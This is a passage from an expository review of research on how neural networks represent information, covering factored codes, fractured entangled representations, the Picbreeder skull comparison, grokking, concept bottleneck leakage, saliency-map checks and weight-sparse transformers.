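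The main experiment used five processes with three hidden dimensions each, so the joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 10. At every step, each process emits a symbol, and one of 432 tokens stands for the combination of all five. The token labels don't show that the tokens have parts.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, compared with 10 expected for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied one process while holding the others fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only a little. The factoring began in the network's first step, which assigns a vector to each token.

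The network in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code. The result is more convincing because networks with 480 dimensions, enough for that code, behaved similarly. The factored code also appeared when each process depended on the ones before it, provided that beliefs about the processes remained independent given the observed tokens.

To test for a preference, the researchers replaced some tokens at random. A token's five symbols are then either all informative or all uninformative, and an observer can't tell which, so beliefs about the processes become correlated. This makes the factored code worse than the joint one. At every noise level, the network still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it later used more dimensions and predicted better.

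Shai and colleagues interpret the early collapse as a built-in preference for factoring. The collapse may instead reflect the order of learning, since Yang and colleagues' theory also predicts that the strongest parts of a representation grow first. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern, so the effect is not specific to transformers. No one yet knows whether ordinary text divides into processes of this kind. If it does, sparse autoencoders may be a poor tool for finding them, because each factor here fills a two-dimensional subspace with a detailed pattern of points instead of a few separate directions.

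### How language models bind properties to entities

A text that mentions a green square and a blue circle raises the binding problem again, because the model has to record which colour goes with which shape. A language model has a separate vector for each token, so "green" and "square" don't have to share one, but the model still has to link them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt used interventions to argue that models do this by adding matching "binding ID" vectors to the representations of an entity and its property. A binding ID resembles one of Smolensky's roles, with the word as its filler.

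In a related case, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to link an answer to its letter. Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the link goes through the option's position in the list, which an interchange intervention can distinguish from the letter. In Muratore and Mathis's example, the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer A, the base's fourth label, while copying the letter should make it answer D.

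Muratore and Mathis tested subspaces for position at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With DAS, the model gave the expected answer in 92% of trials, and in 86% when both the position and the labels differed between the questions. They then changed the labels without retraining the subspaces. With lowercase letters in both questions, every learned subspace worked in all trials. The subspaces also transferred position from a source question with options numbered 1 to 4 to a base question with lettered options in 92–96% of trials.

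The intervention mostly failed in the opposite direction. When the base question had numbered options, the model's answer followed the copied position in only 45–49% of trials, although it normally answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace encodes position in a form that does not depend on the source's labels, but the model must have another way to link an answer to a number.

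## Networks with the same outputs and different representations

Gemma seems to use one mechanism to link answers to letters and another to link them to numbers, although the task is the same. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025, revised October 2026), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that ordinary training often produces such duplicate mechanisms, and that looking only at correct outputs won't reveal them. Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same skull in very different ways.

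### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant as input, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces the whole picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every position, so researchers can display its activations as an image too.

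The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own network, and chose one or more as parents. The software mutated or crossed the parents' networks to make the next generation. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Visitors could publish their images for others to breed further, and nobody set a target. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared first, then a rough face, and only later a skull.

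This network had evolved irregular wiring, with connections that skip between layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same wiring random weights and trained it by gradient descent, all three attempts failed to draw the skull. They therefore rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers, keeping its computation exactly the same by adding units that only carry a value forward to where a later layer uses it. They then built a second network with the same layers and the same mix of nonlinear functions, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture of the skull. The skulls drawn by the two networks look identical.

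The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its activation maps are new, and the rest repeat maps from earlier layers. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the image doesn't become symmetric until the output.

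The researchers also swept single weights, changing one gradually and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeps distort the picture and almost always break its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, sweeps that change the apple's size also alter the stem. Networks that used only ReLU units also learned irregular patterns.

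### What fracture and entanglement mean

Kumar and colleagues call the internal representation of the network trained to produce the skull image a fractured entangled representation (FER). A concept is fractured if the network encodes it in several pieces where one reusable piece would do. Concepts are entangled if they interfere with each other when they should be independent. For example, counting would be fractured if a network had one mechanism for counting bricks and another for apples, and entangled if the kind of object affected the count. In a unified factored representation (UFR), the network encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

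"Unified" is close to "abstract" in the geometric sense. A vision encoder that uses one direction for three dots and another for three spheres is fractured in much the same way. "Factored" is close to "disentangled". But FER and UFR describe the whole network, including its weights, while the earlier definitions describe the vectors at one layer.

Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently when a weight changes. Suppose both output |x|, which is the same for x and −x. Network A has one unit that computes |x| and passes it on with weight 1. Network B has two ReLU units, one active when x is negative and the other when x is positive, and adds their outputs with weights of 1. If we raise A's weight to 1.2, the output rises to 1.2 at both x = −1 and x = 1. If we raise the weight on B's first unit to 1.2, the output rises to 1.2 at x = −1 but stays at 1 at x = 1, because B's output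 is symmetric only when its two weights are equal.

### How much the skull comparison proves

Perhaps the trained skull is as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that don't line up with its units. Network B illustrates this objection. If we rotate its two units by 45 degrees, one new unit computes |x|/√2, which is symmetric, and the other computes x/√2.

Kumar and colleagues first replaced each layer's units with its principal components. In network B, this would recover the symmetric unit exactly, as one of the two components. In the trained skull network, the components looked slightly more organised than the units but far less organised than the evolved network. They then changed whole columns of weights in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained one still lost its shape.

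The random directions are the weaker check. In network B, a symmetric unit is one rotation away, but a random change to the two weights keeps the output symmetric only if both weights change by the same amount, which almost never happens. The objection has a simpler answer for symmetry. Any mixture of symmetric maps is symmetric, so a layer made entirely of symmetric maps would look symmetric in every basis. The trained skull's layers are therefore not such a layer in a different basis. They could still contain some symmetric directions among many asymmetric ones, and neither check rules out separate directions for the eyes and the mouth that principal components do not reveal.

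The same reasoning makes the weight sweeps less independent evidence. If every map in a layer is symmetric, everything computed from that layer is symmetric too, whatever the later weights are, so the symmetric sweeps follow from the symmetric units. Symmetric units don't guarantee separate control of the mouth, so that result adds more evidence.

Kumar and colleagues tried to select sweeps for the paper that show each method at its best but are still representative of most sweeps, and they released the full set. They judge order by eye, but a score could replace this judgment. For instance, we can split any activation map f(x, y) into a symmetric part, [f(x, y) + f(−x, y)]/2, and a remainder, then report the symmetric part's share of the variance. Over x from −1 to 1, this share is 100% for network A's unit and 20% for each of network B's units.

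The comparison is also unequal because the breeding process had information that gradient descent lacked. Picbreeder's visitors saw many variants and chose among them, and their choices carried information about which changes make sense. Gradient descent trained its network on a single skull image, so nothing in the data showed that the mouth could vary. This difference makes it less surprising than Kumar and colleagues suggest that the evolved networks became factored without many examples.

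A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate the effect of people breeding images on Picbreeder from that of the evolutionary algorithm. The same kind of algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the open-ended search matters more than the algorithm, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

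The three images show that networks with orderly and disorderly representations can produce the same picture. This comparison can't establish how often gradient descent produces disorderly representations, especially since the researchers chose Picbreeder networks partly because earlier work had found orderly representations in them.

### Which representations a task allows

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly which representations a two-layer linear network can have when it computes a given function. The function fixes only the product W₂W₁. Errors on new inputs and errors caused by noisy inputs also depend only on this product, so neither can be used to identify a network's representation or to choose between representations that give the same product.

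Noise in the weights is different. Take the smallest possible network, y = w₂w₁x, whose task is to output x, so that w₁w₂ must equal 1. If each weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error at x = 1 is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

Without the tiny last term, this is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but about 100σ² when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. In larger networks, suitably scaled weight noise does the least damage when the total squared size of the representations and the readout weights is as small as possible. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions at this minimum have the same dot products between the representations of different inputs, so the solutions' representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

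Suppose the network in the running example has a separate input unit for each of the four inputs and must output s and c. The most robust representation is then the flat square (k = 0), rotated by any angle. The tetrahedron (k = 1) allows the same outputs, but noise in the weights damages it more easily.

A test on ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits gave similar results. The researchers altered the networks in ways that left every output unchanged, such as adding units with no effect on the output, or duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplicating units increased this sensitivity less than the other changes did, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

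Two networks that compute the same function on every input generalise equally well, however tangled one of them is. This limits Kumar and colleagues' argument that FER harms generalisation, creativity and learning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference between such networks causally, as representations that give the same observed outputs but different results under intervention. The two skull networks could differ in how easily they learn something new, but the sweeps are only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would train both networks on a second face and compare how many steps each needs.

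Robustness to weight noise is also different from having a unified, factored representation. Changing a weight that opens the skull's mouth alters many pixels. This counts as error in Braun and colleagues' measure, but Kumar and colleagues consider it a sign of a good representation.

### Why training might stop at a patchwork

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, reaches a similar view from the philosophy of science. The paper defends the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) had introduced, and adds an explanation of when fragmentation should give way to unity. The explanation for fragmentation has three parts:

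1. **Availability:** A large network can fit its data in many ways, including with separate resources for separate regions of the input. Networks can even memorise random labels perfectly.
2. **Discoverability:** Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it tends to find solutions that work locally before it finds a rule that covers everything.
3. **Stability:** Once a patchwork fits the training data, the training objective provides little reason to reorganise it.

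Unification then requires some pressure towards simplicity, and a simple regularity in the data that the network can represent. Freeborn's main example is addition modulo m, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by m. A transformer trained on some of the possible sums first memorises them and fails on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest jumps to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network and found that it added numbers by combining rotations, using the same procedure for every pair. It was trained with weight decay, which creates pressure towards simplicity by continually shrinking the weights.

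Without weight decay, patchworks can be very slow to disappear, but they are not necessarily permanent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained eight transformers on a similar task without weight decay, and all eight eventually generalised, after a median of 1.255 million steps. Freeborn's claim that such a network stays in its memorising state indefinitely is therefore too strong. One possible reason the transformers generalised is that the usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps adjusting the weights.

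Freeborn also concludes that adding parameters alone won't overcome fragmentation, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork." This conclusion follows if a network's size changes neither the pressure towards simplicity nor the regularities the network can represent, but the paper doesn't test either assumption on networks of different sizes.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions only in certain sparse networks and at certain depths, which vary with the target. Otherwise it finds fractured ones. Which connections remain matters more than how many, and the researchers developed a pruning method to choose which to keep. Their results support Kumar and colleagues' account of dense networks but show that gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured representations.

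### Rewarding regular activations

Sheppard and colleagues tried to obtain orderly representations without breeding. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO, alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer, so it can reconstruct only activations that follow simple patterns. The main network minimises

task error + λ × the UFO's reconstruction error,

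where λ rises from zero early in training so that the main network can begin to learn its task first. The researchers standardise the activations, because the main network could otherwise lower the second term just by shrinking them. They also train the UFO only on the activations it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and the pressure to change them would fade.

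The UFO can compress either one unit's activations across all inputs or one layer's activations for a single input. On the Picbreeder butterfly, both versions produced more symmetric hidden units than ordinary training did. The output still looked like the butterfly, though its body was slightly less accurate. The results varied with the random seed, and poor settings produced bad pictures.

Making units more regular does not necessarily unify them. The version that compresses single units produced many near-copies of the same regular map, and this kind of redundancy is part of what "fractured" means. The researchers show pictures of the units rather than weight sweeps, so it isn't clear whether these networks gained anything like the evolved skull network's separate control of the mouth.

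In the grokking experiment, a two-layer transformer had to learn division modulo 97. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 problems, and the researchers recorded when its accuracy on the other half first reached 99%. With weight decay alone, this took a median of 98,000 steps over eight runs. The table gives the median when they added a UFO. Attention weights set how much the vector for one token draws on the vectors for earlier tokens.

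| What the UFO compresses | Trained on the best-reconstructed activations | Trained on all activations | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only one of eight runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights, for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's unit activations, for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| One unit's activations, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |

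The best version generalised about 12 times sooner than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the same version took a median of 11,000 steps, 114 times fewer than the 1.255 million for unassisted training, but two of its eight runs did not generalise within four million steps. Compressing a layer's attention weights was more reliable. All eight runs generalised, in a median of 16,000 steps.

The random UFOs, which serve as a control, have learned nothing about regularity, yet two of them cut the time by more than half. Some of the benefit therefore comes from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck. Training the UFO selectively brings a further gain in every row.

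The speed-ups are measured in training steps, but each step takes more computation because a second network has to be run and trained. The speed-ups also depend on the baseline. The researchers chose a weight decay of 0.03 partly because it made the baseline generalise reliably at around 100,000 steps, while they tuned the UFO settings by trial and error. All the successful networks end with at least 99% accuracy, so the experiment shows that the pressure makes networks generalise sooner, but not that it leads to a better final representation.

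### Evidence from large models

Kumar and colleagues based their language-model examples on inconsistent answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Newer models have since replaced both, and inconsistent answers were weak evidence of separate mechanisms even then, because a model with a single adding mechanism would also give them if it sometimes misread the numbers.

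GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations. The model may have unified its ways of counting, or it may have enough separate ones to cover every common case. Correct answers are consistent with both, so they aren't evidence against a fractured entangled representation (FER), even though errors are evidence for one. A better test would be to find the weights that a model uses to add pencils, remove those weights, and check whether the model can still add chickens.

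Studies of models' internals provide stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, many of which apply only to numbers in a certain range. Other researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50. In the Othello model, one rule updates three particular squares if a move was just made at A4 and two neighbouring squares are occupied, whereas a person would use one rule for the whole board.

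Freeborn cites the same Othello work as evidence that networks discover real structure, because the model's activations encode the state of the board. The two readings are compatible, because earlier layers may compute the board state with many local rules. An orderly representation at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the network computes it in a unified way.

There is also evidence that gradient descent can learn factored representations. Shai and colleagues' transformers represented five hidden processes in nearly separate subspaces, and in language models, representations of the days of the week form a circle. Sheppard and colleagues accept such findings as signs of good representations for those topics. They also mention Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. As counterevidence,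 they cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that preserved their meaning.

Kumar and colleagues concede that more data, different architectures or a process like grokking might turn fractured representations into unified ones. They propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually learns a single representation of symmetry for all of them. They still worry about new science and art, where examples are always scarce. Sheppard and colleagues likewise suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of rare topics. Their method has so far worked only on small networks with fixed-format inputs, so nobody yet knows whether it would help a large language model with either kind of topic.

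## The argument for better representations over better explanations

Some researchers think that building models with good representations matters more than explaining black boxes, which are models that people can't follow. Their argument has four premises:

1. Two models can behave identically and have different representations.
2. The difference affects how a model handles new combinations, how easily it learns more, and how precisely people can edit it.
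3. Explaining a trained model leaves its representation as it was, and the explanation may be wrong.
4. People can specify what a good representation is, measure how close a model comes to it, and train for it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues a version of this for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. In Rudin's view, people should make these decisions with models they can understand from the start, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. A black box may be too complicated to understand, or opaque only because its owner keeps it secret.

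Sheppard and colleagues defend a version of this argument for neural networks in general. They complain that research on the internals of networks mostly describes representations without judging them. When researchers can't make sense of a network, they tend to blame their tools, although the network may have learned a jumble of rules of thumb. Sheppard and colleagues want a theory of what representations should be like. They consider a representation good if it helps a network generalise and learn, and they deny that every uninterpretable representation is bad. Rudin, by contrast, cares whether a person can follow the model.

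### Same predictions for different reasons

The two skull networks show that networks with equal outputs can have different representations. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in Rudin's data, so a model that does use race could imitate one of these models quite accurately. Anyone who presented the imitation as an explanation would be wrongly telling defendants that the prediction depended on their race.

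Rudin thinks ProPublica journalists made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. They fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Models that agree on every possible input generalise equally well, so differences between their representations can matter only when someone retrains or edits the models, or needs to know the reasons for a prediction. In practice, researchers compare models on a limited set of inputs, so these differences can also affect predictions on new inputs. The evidence that orderly representations improve those predictions is mixed, since they help linear readouts generalise but don't guarantee correct outputs on held-out combinations.

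Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Picbreeder networks adapt and evolve easily, as evidence that better representations help further learning. The grokking experiments don't settle whether they do, because they measured how soon a network generalised on one task, not how easily it learned another. Sheppard and colleagues also compare two students with the same score on a maths exam, only one of whom can explain her answers. Her classmates would probably conclude that she understands more, but in the analogy the other student may understand just as well.

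Rudin's practical reasons are easier to check. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs three entries. These are good reasons to prefer a short, public formula, but they don't show how a neural network should organise its activations.

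### Explanations that do not match the model

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong on some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

This argument applies to explanations that imitate a model's predictions. But a statement about one part of a model can be both short and exactly true. In the running example, one such statement is that the shape output depends only on the projection onto a, whatever the value of k. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether explanations of real networks are accurate.

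Saliency maps, an early test case, shade the pixels of an image according to how much they affect a classifier's output, for example using the gradient, the rate at which a class's score changes with each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains the original network should change in both tests.

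Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same maps with random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network. Two methods that multiply gradients by the input were also misleading. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the values had changed.

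*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of *Sanity Checks* depend on the task and the images, so they do not settle which methods to trust. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed the checks.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car. The highlighted pixels can't show whether the classifier responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", because all three describe the same pixels.

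Concept-based explanations try to fill this gap. They find directions in a network's representation that stand for concepts, such as "wheel", and give each concept an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), tested whether such explanations match even the network's final layer. They calculated the score for each class as

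sum over concepts of (importance for the class × strength in the image),

and compared the result with the network's own score.

The final layer already has this form, apart from a constant, because each class score is the dot product of the representation and one weight vector. Treating that vector as the class's only concept gives a perfectly faithful explanation. Kumar and Ahuja used this explanation to check two earlier measures of faithfulness. One gave the same perfect result after they replaced the importances with random numbers. The other, which trains an extra network to interpret the concepts, gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 98% for a completely random one.

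The table gives their results for seven methods with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. "Misplaced probability" is half the sum of the differences between the network's class probabilities and those calculated from the explanation. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two don't overlap.

| Method | Same top class | Misplaced probability | Rank correlation of class scores |
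|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO (singular value decomposition) | 0.2% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| C-SHAP (concepts chosen to preserve accuracy) | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| CRAFT (repeated matrix factorisation) | 90.6% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| ICE (matrix factorisation) | 98.9% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MCD (a subspace for each concept) | 99.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| HU-MCD (subspaces from segmented images) | 99.7% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 | 0.37 |

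Four methods almost always identify the network's top class but misplace 20–63% of the probability. Some of this error could come from the scale of the scores, since multiplying all of them by the same number changes the probabilities. Rescaling would not affect the rank correlations, which are low for every method. But faithfulness alone isn't enough, because the final layer's own weight vectors get a perfect result with no guarantee that a person could understand them.

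Tools for explaining language models can also mislead. Cross-layer transcoders replace parts of a model with sparse units so that researchers can trace how it reaches an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small artificial model, that these transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single-step ones. The explanation then predicts the right behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

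These results are a reason to test explanations before trusting them, for instance with interventions. Explaining models is still useful because an explanation can lead to a better model. Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, and concedes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this. Developers who know about this shortcut can remove the word and retrain the model.

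### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The most direct way to specify a representation is to name its factors in advance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each named concept, such as "black wings", and then uses those scores to predict the answer, such as a bird's species. In joint training, the whole model minimises

task error + λ × concept error.

In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores.

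Users can correct the concepts when they run the model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist telling a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. This addresses one of Rudin's concerns by giving experts a way to add what they know.

Predicting concepts requires many labels, however. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, tested concept bottlenecks and a weakly supervised autoencoder on dSprites and 3dshapes. Both needed concept labels for almost 40% of the training images to predict the concepts with an average accuracy above 60%.

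A unit can also carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has one unit, "square", which gives these scores:

| Input | Score for "square" |
|---|---|
| Red square | 0.95 |
| Blue square | 0.85 |
| Red circle | 0.15 |
| Blue circle | 0.05 |

With a threshold at 0.5, the unit classifies shape perfectly. But the exact score also reveals the colour, so the second stage could report colour from a unit named "square". Formally, there is leakage about the task when

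I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information. If the answer is colour and the four inputs are equally common, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Marconato and colleagues point out that concept accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is insufficient to detect this.

Leakage can cause a user's correction to introduce a new error. Suppose the model gives a blue square a shape score of 0.05, misclassifying it as a blue circle. A user corrects the shape by setting the score to 1. The closest score in the training data is 0.95, which belongs to red squares, so the model may now output the wrong colour. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that avoid this by rounding each concept score to 0 or 1. It also warns that models which represent each concept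 by a vector may leak more. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate measures for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts, and reports both kinds in these vector-based models.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that removing all leakage makes many models useless, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts can't identify reptiles reliably. In an experiment on bird species, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends "benign" leakage, and argues that corrections can still be useful if training also minimises the task error when every concept has its true value.

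In the example, the model could keep colour in an extra, unnamed unit, so that correcting the shape would leave colour unchanged. This restores both accuracy and disentanglement, but people can no longer follow the whole decision from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not.

### What a label guarantees

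Marconato and colleagues argue that concepts are interpretable only if they match those of the person receiving the explanation. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. The researchers call this match "alignment", and they prove that leakage is a failure of disentanglement and therefore of alignment.

Disentanglement alone is not sufficient for alignment with human concepts. The definition requires only that each unit depend on at most one factor, so even a constant code satisfies it. Suppose the factors that generate the data are shape and "match" (whether an input is a red square or blue circle). A code with one unit for each factor is disentangled, but a person who thinks in shapes and colours would find the "match" unit puzzling. An aligned representation can therefore be specified only for a particular audience, and people have to supply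 information about their own concepts.

John Wentworth, who developed natural latents, raises a more basic doubt in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). Wentworth considers a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet. The model would behave in exactly the same way if random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", although these labels make it look easy to interpret. Checking whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking a neuron in a neural network, and the label may persuade people that they needn't check.

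The labels in a concept bottleneck affect training, so they do more than name the units. But leakage shows that a unit can match its label and still encode other information. This objection applies less to Rudin's small models, because their inputs are facts such as age and the number of previous offences, whose meaning doesn't depend on what the model learns. Size also matters, as a reader of Wentworth's post replied, because five unlabelled parameters are easier to interpret than 5,000.

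### The price of readable models

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The main example is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a short list of rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Together, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also worked on predicting faults in New York's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results and correcting the data led to larger gains.

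Both cases began with meaningful inputs, such as age or the history of a cable. Individual pixels and word fragments have no such meaning, so a network has to learn a useful representation of them. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

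Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability* that a representation's classifiability and interpretability can rise together. They tested 14 pretrained image classifiers. For each one, they measured how strongly an image's representation matched each concept in a list, set the weakest matches to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. Their interpretability score is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a classifier that used the original representation, averaged over different numbers of remaining concepts.

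More accurate networks tended to have higher scores, especially within the same family of models. This held for four types of concept list and four image datasets. Training a network further to raise its score also improved its accuracy.

However, the score measures how much accuracy remains after the conversion to concepts, not whether anyone understands the result. On ImageNet, the list contained 4,751 concepts expressed in words, which is more than the number of dimensions the representations have. Before any concepts are set to zero, almost any list of that length would preserve all the information, even if its vectors were random. The score was also high early in training, when both classifiers were poor. The finding is good evidence that accuracy and readable structure need not conflict in ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that a network can be forced to use people's concepts without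 losing accuracy.

One direct attempt to train language models for readability took a great deal of compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could do the task when every other unit was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

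One circuit closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The presence of an opening mark and its type are represented by separate units, as the unit definition of disentanglement requires.

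Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The circuit is readable, but its method is poor. From their explanation of the circuit, the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error.

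A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside the researchers accept in return for clean circuits.

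Ordinary training may also produce more readable structure than the argument assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that descriptions based on the individual neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders.

### Why good representations still need explanations

Nobody can tell whether training has produced a good representation without examining it. Kumar and colleagues judged the skull networks by looking at their units and changing their weights. Sheppard and colleagues accept that the field lacks good measures of fractured representations. Standard disentanglement scores also have serious errors.

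Even models designed to be readable need faithful explanations. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. But the circuit search could also find circuits for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

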